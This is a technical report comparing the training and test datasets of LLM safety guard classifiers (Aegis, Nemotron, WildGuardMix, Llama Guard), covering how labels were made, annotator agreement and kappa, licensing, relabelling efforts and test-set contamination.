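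### Aegis 1.0

NVIDIA used human annotators from the start. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data and generated responses with a Mistral model. A team of 12 labelled the results, with at least three people labelling each item. The researchers had collected 26,541 items when they wrote the paper and used about 11,000 in their experiments. The test set has 1,199 items, of which 639 are unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous.

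Ghosh and colleagues introduced the label "Needs Caution" for ambiguous items so that annotators would not have to call them unsafe. They trained one version of their classifier to treat these items as unsafe and another to treat them as safe. Anyone using the data can make the same choice because the ambiguous items are labeled separately.

The main limitation of Aegis is that annotators labelled whole conversations. If a user asked for something harmful and the chatbot refused, the label doesn't distinguish the request from the refusal. The release that was then the latest also did not include the text of each turn separately, so Rao and colleagues could not use the Aegis test set to test judgements of responses. They used 359 items that contained only prompts.

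### Aegis 2.0

The second Aegis dataset has separate labels for prompts and responses. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, describe 34,248 items in three groups:

- 16,880 prompts alone, with human labels.
- 12,168 pairs with human labels. The responses come from Mistral 7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests.
- 5,200 harmful prompts with refusals. Google's Gemma 2 27B wrote these refusals on instruction because Mistral 7B produced too few, and all of them have the label "safe".

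The prompts come from hh-rlhf and three smaller public collections, one of which consists of jailbreak prompts. The researchers set aside 1,984 items for testing.

Annotators still judged each conversation as a whole, and the researchers then derived separate labels for the prompt and the response. The prompt took the annotators' majority label for the conversation. If that label was safe, the response was labeled safe too. If it was unsafe, three language models, which Ghosh and colleagues call a jury, each labeled the response, and the researchers used the majority label. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the chatbot declines. The annotators mark the conversation as unsafe, so the prompt is labeled unsafe, but the jury should label the response safe.

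The Aegis 2.0 procedure can label a safe question unsafe because of its answer. In the Llama Guard paper's tiger example, only the answer is unsafe, but annotators following this procedure would presumably mark the whole conversation as unsafe, and the question would get the same label. Ghosh and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a prompt that draws out a harmful response should count as unsafe. Because the rule is public, anyone who trains on the data can allow for it.

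The Aegis 2.0 paper also documents how the researchers chose the jury. They tested four models and eight wordings of the question on 2,000 random items, then chose the combination of models and wording whose verdicts correlated best with WildGuard's. They could not use WildGuard directly because of its licence. WildGuard was trained mainly on GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 influenced the choice of jury even though it labelled nothing in Aegis 2.0.

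Ghosh and colleagues also publish the eight-step instructions they gave annotators, along with a policy that lists what is and isn't acceptable in each category. Annotators had to judge the context rather than single words and choose as few categories as possible. The policy permits general information about what a drug contains and how people make it, but not step-by-step instructions. Annotators could also consult a regularly updated list of frequently asked questions, and they met every two weeks to discuss common disagreements, so some of the rules that shaped the labels may exist only in those discussions.

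"Needs Caution" is the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled items, or 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe when they trained their models, which makes 52% of the human-labelled items unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would raise the share to 65%. Readers could not see this decision in a summary that gave only the final split between safe and unsafe.

The paper's total of 86,736 human labels looks wrong. Ghosh and colleagues report at least three labels for each item, which would come to at least 87,144 for 29,048 items. The 86,736 figure also appears in the first Aegis paper, where it fits the 26,541 items collected by then, so they may have carried it over without updating it.

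### The multilingual Nemotron set

NVIDIA has since renamed Aegis 2.0 the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 and used it to build a much larger set. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 items in nine languages. It required no new human labelling. The process has four stages:

1. A language model separates items tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is cultural.
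2. A second model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrites the cultural items for each target culture while they are still in English. The joke request might become one about Sardars (Sikhs) for Indian users. Four models then label the new version, and it stays in the dataset only if their majority label matches the original.
3. Google Translate translates the text.
4. A program translates it back into English, and a guard classifier labels the result. If the label has changed, the item is removed. Another model rates the quality of the translation, and items with low scores are removed too.

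The researchers also generated 10,000 jailbreak items in English and translated them. Four models labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the majority label matched the label from the large Qwen3 model, one of the four.

The row count overstates how many separate judgements the dataset contains. Aegis 2.0 and the jailbreak items total about 44,000 English items. Keeping all of them in nine languages would give about 398,000 rows, which is close to the actual size, so most rows are versions of the same English originals. The labels also depend on the original annotators, who all lived in the United States. If a joke is acceptable to Americans but deeply offensive in Thai, the second stage may discard the Thai version because its label changed. A researcher studying such differences would not find them in the remaining rows.

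The origin of the labels is also a complication. Joshi and colleagues warn that another guard model, PolyGuard, may be hard to use commercially because it depends on labels from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. But a version of PolyGuard was one of the four jurors, which readers can tell only because the paper names them.

### Licences and access

WildGuardMix contains thousands of harmful prompts, and its rows could help someone produce harmful content. Rao and colleagues therefore planned a gated release, in which users must accept terms before they download the data. Ai2 announced WildGuardMix as an open dataset, but "open" here means available to people who agree to those terms.

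NVIDIA aimed to put fewer limits on use. Ghosh and colleagues promised to release Aegis 2.0 under a licence that permits commercial use, though they planned to monitor access carefully. They had a legal department check the licences of the prompt collections and chose response models that allow commercial use. Joshi and colleagues released the multilingual set on similar terms.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, WildGuardMix is unsuitable for training commercial products because its makers generated 85% of the training set with GPT-4, and OpenAI restricts how people may use its models' output. Ai2 could not remove that restriction with a licence of its own.

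The difference in commercial terms matters less to someone who only wants to examine the data, because reading rows, counting categories and comparing prompts with a test set are all research uses. It becomes important when a company wants to correct the labels and train its own guard on the corrected data.

### Degrees of release

The table shows where each dataset's contents came from, according to its makers. "People" means human annotators, and the human votes row gives the number of votes collected per item.

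| | WildGuardMix, training | WildGuardMix, test | Aegis 1.0 | Aegis 2.0 | Nemotron v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt labels | GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation service or the intended label | People | People, for the whole conversation | People, for the whole conversation | From Aegis 2.0, with model checks; model jury for jailbreaks |
| Response labels | GPT-4 or the intended label | People | None separate | People if the conversation is safe, otherwise a model jury; refusals safe by default | From Aegis 2.0, with model checks; model jury for jailbreaks |
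| Human votes | None, apart from an audit | 3 | At least 3 | At least 3, except for synthetic refusals | No new ones |
| Response models | Eight named models and GPT-4 | Same pool of eight | Mistral | Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B | As Aegis 2.0; Mixtral 8x22B for jailbreaks |
| Labelling instructions | A prompt for GPT-4 | Full annotator instructions | Annotator guidelines | Annotator instructions and policy | Aegis 2.0 taxonomy |
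| Harm categories | 13, for synthetic prompts | 13 | 13 main, 9 sparse | 12 core, 9 fine-grained | As Aegis 2.0 |
| Division of the data | Training | Test | Training and test | Training and test | Training, validation and test |

WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 assign categories differently. Aegis 2.0 annotators read a conversation and picked the categories it violated, while a synthetic prompt in WildGuardMix gets its category from the topic GPT-4 was told to write about. If GPT-4 drifted from a fraud topic to a privacy topic, the category would still be fraud. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues regard WildGuardMix as having only yes-or-no labels, and they had to use a separate program to estimate its topics.

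Separate votes are more informative than a final label. Three annotators can label a row "unsafe" unanimously or by two to one, and the split vote is much better evidence of where the boundary is uncertain. In the Aegis 2.0 paper, each human-labelled item has three or more annotations, each of which names a category. Where GPT-4 supplied a single label, there are no votes to publish, so even full disclosure of WildGuard's training rows would not show how uncertain those labels are.

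Filtering also removes evidence of disagreement. Rao and colleagues dropped test items on which annotators could not agree, and Joshi and colleagues dropped cultural adaptations when the jury disagreed with the original label. Both are sensible ways to get clean data, but the missing items are probably among the hardest, and an outsider who measured disagreement in the published rows would underestimate how often it occurred.

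### How other guard models compare

Rao and colleagues compare 11 moderation tools by whether their makers released the weights and the training data. The last three rows of the table below add other models, using assessments by Joshi and colleagues.

| Tool | Weights released | Training data released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | No |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | No |
| Aegis-Guard (first version) | Yes | Yes |
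| HarmBench classifiers | Yes | No |
| MD-Judge | Yes | No |
| LibrAI harm classifier | Yes | No |
| LibrAI refusal classifier | Yes | No |
| BeaverDam | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No | No |
| GPT-4 | No | No |
| WildGuard | Yes | Yes |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Yes | No |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Yes | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA) | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 11 tools in the original comparison have open weights, but only three of those nine have open training data, so Meta followed the usual practice when it released Llama Guard's weights without its training data. IBM and Google have done likewise with their guard models, while NVIDIA has continued to publish its data. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists the multilingual dataset as the model's training data. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* (2026), which describes a newer and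 smaller guard that can explain its classifications, links to Aegis 2.0 and to another dataset made for reasoning about content safety.

A "yes" in the last column covers only the examples used to fine-tune the classifier. All these guards start from a general language model, and the companies that make such models rarely publish their training data. WildGuard, for example, starts from Mistral 7B.

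Aegis-Guard is a less clear-cut case because Ghosh and colleagues built it by training Llama Guard further on about 11,000 Aegis items. Its "yes" is correct for NVIDIA's data, but the model had already learned from Meta's unpublished data. Someone who read every Aegis item still couldn't tell whether a particular verdict came from NVIDIA's labels or Meta's. For Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, which avoided Llama Guard's training data but not the safety training that Meta gives its chat models.

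## Labelling quality: what can be measured with and without the rows

The labels in a guard dataset can be good or bad in three different senses:

- The labellers may or may not agree with each other. Researchers can measure this by giving several people the same items, even if nobody knows the right answers.
- The labels may or may not follow the written policy. To find out, someone who knows the policy has to recheck a sample.
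- The policy itself may or may not be a good one. No statistic about the labels can settle this, because it depends on what people want a chatbot to do.

Under the first Llama Guard's self-harm rule, a reply to a suicidal user is unsafe unless it links to health resources. If three labellers all mark a kind reply without a link as unsafe, they agree with each other and follow the policy. A reader who thinks the reply was fine is objecting to the policy, not to the labels. If all three forget the rule and mark the reply as safe, they agree just as well, but their labels are wrong.

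### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two labellers mark the same way. It can be misleadingly high when unsafe items are rare, as in these invented labels for 100 responses.

| | Second labeller: unsafe | Second labeller: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: unsafe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First labeller: safe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

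The labellers agree on 92 of the 100 responses. But each marks 95 as safe, so they would agree on most of them even if each had picked five responses at random and called those unsafe. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. In the example, p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low value is fair because only one of the nine flagged responses was flagged by both labellers.

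If each labeller had marked half the responses as unsafe, p_e would be 0.5 and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Raw agreement percentages from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the datasets have similar shares of unsafe items.

### WildGuard's test annotators

For three or more labellers, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It has the same form, but p_o is the average agreement over all pairs of labellers. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and the WildGuard paper reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm, which it describes as moderate to substantial agreement.

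It is possible to work out roughly what 0.55 means in practice. Suppose half of all votes were "harmful", so that p_e is 0.5. A kappa of 0.55 then requires an average pair agreement of 0.775. When three annotators are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and when they split two to one, only one pair does. An average of 0.775 means they were unanimous on about two thirds of the prompts. On the remaining third, the published label is the opinion of two people against one. (This ignores an "unsure" option that the annotators also had.)

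Rao and colleagues selected their annotators carefully, recruiting people with a record of approved work and keeping only those who matched the researchers' own answers on at least 80% of a screening task. The instructions explain some of the difference between the three scores. They define refusal in detail, but for harm they list four broad groups of content and then add anything that is harmful "by common sense" in the annotator's best judgement, so two people can follow them and still give different answers.

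### The audit of GPT-4's labels

WildGuard's training set has few human labels, so the paper also collected human votes on 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled and counted how often the majority matched GPT-4.

| Label | Agreement with the human vote | Sampling margin | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 92% | ±2.4 points | 0.83 |
| Response harm | 82% | ±3.4 points | 0.57 |
| Refusal | 95% | ±1.9 points | 0.90 |

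The margins account for the 500 items being only a sample. For a share p measured on n items, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The true agreement on response harm could plausibly be from about 79% to 85%.

Rao and colleagues give no kappas for the audit. The estimates in the last column assume that the 500 items had the same mix as the synthetic pairs in the final training set. About 59% of those pairs have a harmful prompt, and half of the responses are refusals. If every response that complies with a harmful prompt is harmful, about 30% of all responses are harmful. Since most responses are then harmless, chance agreement is more likely, and an agreement rate of 82% is less impressive than it looks.

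Rao and colleagues conclude from the audit that GPT-4's labels are high quality. That is a reasonable description of the results for prompts and refusals, but not for response harm. The final training set has 35,642 of these synthetic pairs. If a human majority would disagree with 18% of their response labels, that is about 6,400 labels.

The disagreements between GPT-4 and the human majority would not all be mistakes by GPT-4, because the majority label is itself uncertain on a question where the kappa is only 0.50. GPT-4 and the annotators may also have applied different policies, since the annotators had written definitions of harm and the GPT-4 prompt in the paper has none. The researchers tried adding guidelines to this prompt, but the short version did best across their evaluations.

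The audit also covers only the synthetic pairs, which make up 41% of the 86,759 training items. Rao and colleagues considered it unnecessary to audit the other sources, which include 9,491 prompts from earlier datasets. Because the rows are public, a researcher who disagrees could draw 500 of those prompts, apply the printed instructions and publish the result with its own margin of error.

The researchers checked the test set by using GPT-4 to pick out doubtful human labels. This could find the annotators' mistakes, but not those that GPT-4 also made. It may also have brought some test labels closer to GPT-4's, which would slightly favour WildGuard, a model trained mostly on GPT-4's labels.

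### Agreement in Aegis

Ghosh and colleagues report that agreement among the Aegis annotators was about 74%, and the Aegis 2.0 paper repeats the figure. They give no kappa, and they don't explain whether annotators had to match on safe or unsafe, or on the harm category as well. The difference matters:

- If the figure refers to safe or unsafe and the two labels are about equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is about 0.48.
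- If it refers to the category, chance agreement is much lower because there are more options. With the category shares published for Aegis 1.0, it is about 0.20, which gives a kappa of about 0.68.

The first result would be slightly worse than WildGuard's for prompt harm, and the second would be clearly better. The paper doesn't give the right figure, but if the dataset is open, readers can calculate it from the separate votes for each item.

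NVIDIA's team also checked whether labels followed the policy. According to Ghosh and colleagues, project leads re-evaluated at least 15 of every 100 items that three annotators had completed, and sent back corrections with brief explanations. Between batches, annotators spent at least one full working day correcting their own labels. These checks probably improved the data, but readers can't calculate an error rate from them because the paper doesn't report how many labels were changed.

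In one experiment in the Aegis 2.0 paper, Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of a labelling decision by comparing a classifier trained on the model jury's labels for responses with one trained only on the annotators' labels for whole conversations.

| Test set | F1 with jury labels | F1 with conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test set, responses | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.521 |
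| WildGuard's test set, prompts | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| OpenAI's moderation set, prompts | 0.789 | 0.793 |

The training rows had the same text in both cases. With conversation labels, a polite refusal of a bomb-making request counts as unsafe because the request was, so the classifier learns to flag refusals. Better agreement could not have prevented this, because the response labels would have been wrong even if the annotators had been unanimous about every conversation.

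Some of the improvement may come from how Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury. They selected it for its agreement with WildGuard's verdicts, and WildGuard's makers labelled the responses in both test sets. Still, removing the jury's labels lowered the scores for responses by about a third and hardly changed those for prompts, as would be expected if refusals had been mislabelled.

### What happens when others relabel the data

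Publishing a dataset also lets outsiders relabel it. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including 9,219 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,939 from WildGuardMix, to create GuardZoo. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labelled each item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, picked from 15 categories. The researchers accepted a label only if all three models gave the same verdict and categories. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

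The 38% figure doesn't show that 38% of the original labels were doubtful, because an item can go to the human annotators even when all three models classify it as unsafe, if one of them adds a second category. The taxonomy was also new, so a changed label could reflect a changed policy. Mo and colleagues do not report how many of the original safe and unsafe labels they overturned, which would be the most informative figure for judging label quality in Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

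Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as a human-annotated benchmark, but models alone supplied 62% of the final labels, and a mistake that all three models made would have passed without human review. For the disputed items, they used a professional team with a qualifying exam and daily spot checks, but they give no kappa for this team.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) relabelled WildGuardMix to train a multilingual guard model that uses the same categories as Llama Guard 3, because WildGuardMix had no labels for those categories. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each labelled the English items. Where their labels conflicted, *PolyGuard* used the original WildGuardMix labels and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B, to decide. The third model tended to find more violations, so the final labels lean towards "unsafe". If an item is labelled safe in WildGuardMix and unsafe in the new set, the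 cause could be an error in WildGuardMix or the third model's tendency to find more violations.

The researchers also had three annotators label each item in a sample of 50 for each of 16 languages. Agreement among annotators averaged 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Majority labels for the English text and its translation agreed much more closely, at 0.94. Translation therefore seems to have preserved the meaning, while the annotators disagreed about what counts as harmful. Neither figure measures how often the annotators agreed with the automatic labels.

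Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as a labeller, so PolyGuard's training data includes verdicts from a model trained on labels that only Meta can inspect. A version of PolyGuard was later part of the model jury for NVIDIA's multilingual Nemotron dataset. A consistent mistake in Meta's labels could have spread to both datasets, and a reader of the Nemotron rows could not trace it back to its source.

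In a third project, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked directly for wrong labels, using a framework they built to avoid the expense of having people clean a whole dataset. They applied it to 11 datasets made from well-known sources, including Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data. They found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels, and models trained on the corrected data performed better.

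Llama Guard's prompts also came from Anthropic's data, but Meta took only the prompts and had its red team label everything anew, so it did not use the labels that Zhu and colleagues corrected. Their result shows that errors at this level are normal in published safety data. At that rate, Llama Guard's 10,500 training rows would contain about 650 wrong labels, but Meta has published nothing to show whether its own labels are better or worse.

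### What is known about Llama Guard's labels

The main evidence of label quality for the first version is that Inan and colleagues say they "have confidence in the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning". They may be right, since the labellers were specialists on Meta's staff who probably knew the policy better than most hired annotators would. But the paper gives no figure for agreement between labellers and describes no second review of a random sample, which would show how often the labels contradicted the policy.

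Such checks can be inexpensive. Rao and colleagues spent a total of $4,305 on annotators for the recruitment rounds, the test set and the 500-item audit.

The paper's figures limit how common one kind of labelling error could be. On the internal test set, at a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864 for prompts. About 48% of the prompts in the full dataset were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the model disagreed with Meta's labels on about 12% of prompts. The figures for responses give almost the same result.

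If the labellers sometimes slipped at random, for example by clicking the wrong button, the model could not predict which test items were affected, so nearly all of these slips would appear as disagreements between the model and the labels. Random slips can therefore affect at most about 12% of the labels. The true rate is probably well below that, because some disagreements must be the model's own mistakes.

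If the whole red team misread a rule in the same way, the model would learn that systematic error. The test set is a random quarter of the same labelled data, so it would contain the error too, and the model would score well by repeating it. A high score on this test set is therefore evidence that the labels are consistent, but not that they follow the written policy.

Meta has not published its internal test set, so nobody outside the company can repeat even this limited check. The check also applies only to the first version of Llama Guard. Meta later relabelled the data under new taxonomies and used Llama models as labellers for some versions.

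### Four explanations for one disagreement

Outsiders can still run Llama Guard on data that other people have labelled and count the disagreements. Mo and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B matched the benchmark's safe or unsafe label on 70% of the GuardZoo test items. A disagreement can have at least four causes, so the other 30% does not by itself show that the training labels were poor.

Imagine a response that states the normal maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The outside label is "safe", and Llama Guard's verdict is "unsafe".

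- **Wrong training label.** Meta's policy allows such responses, but its labellers marked similar ones as unsafe by mistake.
- **Policy mismatch.** Meta's policy treats the response as specialised medical advice, and its labellers applied that policy correctly. The people who labelled the test set had a more permissive policy.
- **Failure to generalise.** Meta's policy allows the response and its labels were right, but the model drew the wrong lesson from them. Perhaps it learned to associate doses with overdoses.
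- **Error in the outside label.** The test set's own policy forbids dosage advice, and its annotator overlooked this.

An outsider can investigate some of these explanations, but the training rows would help with most of them.

| Cause | What a researcher could do with the rows and guidelines | What a researcher can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training label | Find similar rows and check their labels against the guidelines | Nothing conclusive |
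| Policy mismatch | Check whether the guidelines support the labels on similar rows | Compare the written policies, or change the policy in the model's input |
| Failure to generalise | Check whether similar rows are missing, or present with correct labels | Reword the item and see whether the verdict changes |
| Error in the outside label | The rows are not needed | Relabel the item under the test set's policy |

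Outsiders can confirm or rule out only the last cause without Meta's help. Their other tests are useful but ambiguous. A researcher might add a sentence to the input policy that allows dosage information. If the verdict changes to "safe", a difference in policy becomes a more likely cause, although the added sentence could also have overridden an error learned from wrong labels. If the verdict stays the same, the model may be poor at following written policies, a skill it also learned from the hidden rows. A verdict that stays the same across 50 paraphrases is probably not an accident, but it could come from a correct rule or from a mistake the labellers made consistently.

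#### Two training sets with the same result

A classifier's errors alone can't show how good its training labels are. Suppose a policy allows ordinary questions about doses but forbids requests for help with an overdose, and two companies each train a simple classifier to apply it. Each classifier gives a new prompt the most common label among the ten training prompts most similar to it.

| Training prompts | Clean set | Noisy set |
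|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with an overdose | 30, labelled unsafe | 30, labelled unsafe |
| Ordinary questions about doses | None | 20, wrongly labelled unsafe |
| Other harmless health questions | 50, labelled safe | 50, labelled safe |
| Share of wrong labels | 0 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

An outsider tests both classifiers on 40 ordinary questions about doses and 40 other harmless health questions. The classifier trained on the clean set flags all 40 dose questions because the closest prompts in its training data are the overdose requests, which mention the same drugs and quantities. The classifier trained on the noisy set also flags all 40, because the closest prompts in its training data are the mislabelled questions. Both pass the other health questions, so each scores 50% and makes exactly the same mistakes.

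The outsider can't tell which company has perfect labels and which has 20% wrong. The company with perfect labels should add ordinary questions about doses, and the other should correct the 20 labels it has.

More tests might distinguish these two classifiers. For instance, questions about vitamin doses could be close to the mislabelled rows and far from the overdose requests. But someone could then invent another pair of training sets that gives the same results on those questions too. Llama Guard is far more complicated than a classifier that looks up ten neighbours, so its labels are even harder to infer from its verdicts.

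To distinguish a wrong label from a different policy, a researcher needs the labelling guidelines as well as the rows. If a third company had the same 100 rows as the noisy set but its policy forbade all dosage advice, every label would be correct.

### When final accuracy is enough

For a company choosing a filter, the quality of the training labels often doesn't matter as long as the finished model is accurate. The company can collect a large sample of its own users' conversations, have people label them carefully under its own policy, and count each candidate's errors. If Llama Guard does best on this test, the company has good reason to use it, whatever Meta's labels were like.

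The argument depends on the test labels being correct and independent of the training labels. Suppose Meta's labellers misread one rule in the policy and mislabelled 5% of the items in both the training and test data. On the internal test set, a model that reproduced the misreading perfectly would score 100% and rank above a model that applied the policy correctly, which would score 95%.

Public test sets can mislead in a similar way. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* covers ten datasets that researchers commonly use to compare image, text and audio models, and warns that label errors could mislead people about which model works best in practice. The risk is greatest when the difference between two models' scores is smaller than the share of doubtful labels. This could easily happen with guard classifiers if a third of the test labels were decided by two-to-one votes.

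A single accuracy figure can also hide errors that are rare in the test but important to a particular user. If only ten of 5,000 test items concern medication, a model can get all ten wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital would notice the problem if it tested the model on its own conversations, but not if it relied on a published score. It could not look for the problem in Meta's training rows either, because they are undisclosed.

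Finally, people who build on Llama Guard need to know whether its errors are systematic, as well as how accurate it is. NVIDIA trained the first Aegis-Guard on top of Llama Guard, and Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label training data. In both cases, the new model can inherit the old one's systematic errors. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of labels, but the new model can learn a mistake that Llama Guard makes every time as if it were part of the policy.

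## Contamination: test prompts that may be in the training data

People use a guard classifier's test score to predict how well it will handle new conversations. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, can make that prediction too optimistic because the model may have learned the answers to those items rather than how to judge others. Meta has confirmed that Llama Guard 2's training data overlaps with BeaverTails, a public dataset that researchers use to test guard classifiers, but has not disclosed the size of the overlap.

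### What a test can share with the training data

Imagine a training row that contains the question "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" and a refusal. Its labels are "unsafe" for the question and "safe" for the refusal. A test can overlap with this row in four ways:

- The test may contain the same prompt with a different response. If the task is to judge prompts, the model has already seen the whole input and could repeat the label it learned. If the task is to judge responses, it has seen only half. Remembering that the question is dangerous still helps when most of the test's answers to dangerous questions are harmful, but it causes false alarms when most of them are refusals.
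- The test may contain the same prompt and the same response. The model has then seen the complete input for both tasks.
- The test may also give the item the same label as the training row. Remembering a label raises the score only if the test's makers chose the same one. If they followed a different policy, the memory can lower the score.
- The test may share no items with the training data but contain similar ones, such as other questions about break-ins by the same writers. The model has no answer to recall, but it has practised on this kind of question and will probably do better than on messages from, say, a bank's customers.

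*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. In direct contamination, the test item gets into the training data, and keeping the test private prevents this. In derivative contamination, the model trains on the material from which someone made the test. Keeping the test private doesn't help because the source material is still available. In distributional contamination, which is close to the fourth case above, the items are new, but the model has trained on so many with the same pattern that they no longer test the intended skill.

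Under this scheme, the BeaverTails overlap is derivative, even where the shared text is identical. Llama Guard's training data and BeaverTails both include prompts from Anthropic, so Meta could have trained on some of the BeaverTails test prompts even if the test set had stayed secret.

### The overlap with BeaverTails

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and one other source. They kept only the first question of each conversation, as Meta did for Llama Guard. If both teams picked the same conversation, they got the same prompt, unless Ji and colleagues had added context to a question that seemed too short.

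The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the prompt-response pairs under a policy with 14 harm categories. Meta produced its own responses and labels, so the known overlap is only in the prompts.

A single shared prompt can affect several test items. The smaller release, BeaverTails-30k, has 30,207 pairs but 7,774 different prompts, or almost four responses per prompt.

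In the Llama Guard 2 model card on Hugging Face, Meta says the overlap is in the test split of BeaverTails-30k. Meta's internal test set and BeaverTails both started from Anthropic's prompts, and Meta suggests that the two teams might have used different splits of Anthropic's data. For example, if the BeaverTails team divided the data in its own way, a question that Meta trained on from Anthropic's training split could also be in the BeaverTails test split.

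Meta divided BeaverTails-30k again, following the Anthropic splits used in its internal datasets, so that any question in the training portion of its own data would also be in the training portion of BeaverTails. Meta could then test on the rest.

The card doesn't link to these new splits, list their prompts or give their size. Unless Meta has published them elsewhere, outsiders can't repeat its BeaverTails test. They can download the standard test split, but they don't know which prompts to remove, so their scores would cover an unknown mix of training prompts and new ones.

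Meta's new splits may also have skewed the same card's comparison of Llama Guard 2 with MD-Judge. MD-Judge's makers trained it partly on BeaverTails. If they used the standard training split, Meta's new test split could contain some of the rows they trained on, which would favour MD-Judge.

Outsiders might be able to approximate Meta's splits. Anthropic's harmlessness data are publicly divided into training and test parts. If Meta followed that division, an outsider could keep only the BeaverTails prompts that occur in Anthropic's test part. But Inan and colleagues described a random split for the first Llama Guard, which nobody outside Meta could reconstruct. Even if Meta did follow Anthropic's division, few prompts would remain, because the test part is only about 5% of the harmlessness data.

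### Meta's own test set

The random split may also have put some of the same prompts in both the training data and the internal test set for the first version. Inan and colleagues don't specify whether each Anthropic prompt received one response or several, or whether the split kept all the responses to a prompt together.

If every prompt had two responses, one of each kind, and Meta split the prompt-response pairs randomly 3:1 between training and test, about three quarters of the test prompts would also be in the training set, along with the labels that Meta's red team gave them under the same policy. This would be much more serious than the BeaverTails overlap. If each prompt had only one response, the problem would be limited to prompts that occur more than once in Anthropic's data.

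### Whether later versions inherit the overlap

The first Llama Guard's training data probably overlaps with BeaverTails too, and since each version reuses earlier data, a shared prompt could still be in Llama Guard 4's training data. The Llama Guard 3 8B model card doesn't mention BeaverTails or removing overlapping rows. It reports results only on internal test sets and XSTest, a small public test for false alarms, so it contains no BeaverTails score that the overlap could distort.

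Meta cleaned the data for Llama Guard 3 and may have dropped some of the shared prompts, but it has not described any step meant to remove test items. If all 10,500 original rows remain, they still share the same number of prompts with BeaverTails, even in a training set of 300,000 rows. The model may memorize each shared prompt less well because the original rows make up a smaller part of its training. But the added data could contain more test prompts, and nobody outside Meta knows where many of the later prompts came from.

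Llama Guard 2's training data includes hard samples with rewritten policies and flipped labels, so a prompt shared with BeaverTails could appear once in a safe example and once in an unsafe one. Memorizing the prompt alone would not help the model classify it, because the model would also have to memorize which policy went with which label.

### Other datasets with Anthropic prompts

Other tests besides BeaverTails are at risk of contamination. Many teams reused Anthropic's prompts because they were public, plentiful and written by people. In the appendices to the WildGuard paper, Rao and colleagues trace several datasets back to these prompts. The table combines their account with reports from the datasets' makers.

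| Dataset | Link to Anthropic's prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | First questions from the red-teaming data, plus another source | Responses |
| SafeRLHF | Shares its prompts with BeaverTails | Responses |
| Aegis 1.0 | Harmlessness prompts from hh-rlhf | Prompts |
| Aegis 2.0 | hh-rlhf and three smaller collections | Prompts and responses |
| Nemotron v3 | Translated and adapted versions of Aegis 2.0 | Prompts and responses |
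| GuardZoo | Includes 9,219 items from Aegis 2.0 | Safe or unsafe overall |
| WildGuardMix, training set | 9,491 prompts | Not a test |
| WildGuardMix, test set | None: all prompts are synthetic | Prompts and responses |

The figure of 9,491 prompts overstates the link between WildGuardMix's training set and Llama Guard, because 6,000 of them come from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Meta doesn't name as a source for Llama Guard. The other 3,491 prompts, which make up 4% of the WildGuardMix training set, consist of 3,099 that Aegis had already used, 243 red-teaming prompts from another safety dataset and 149 harmlessness prompts.

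The Aegis 1.0 test may be more exposed to contamination than BeaverTails. Rao and colleagues used only its standalone prompts, so any prompt shared with the training data is a complete test input. Because Aegis-Guard starts from Llama Guard, it could have been trained on the same Anthropic prompt twice, first with Meta's label and then with NVIDIA's.

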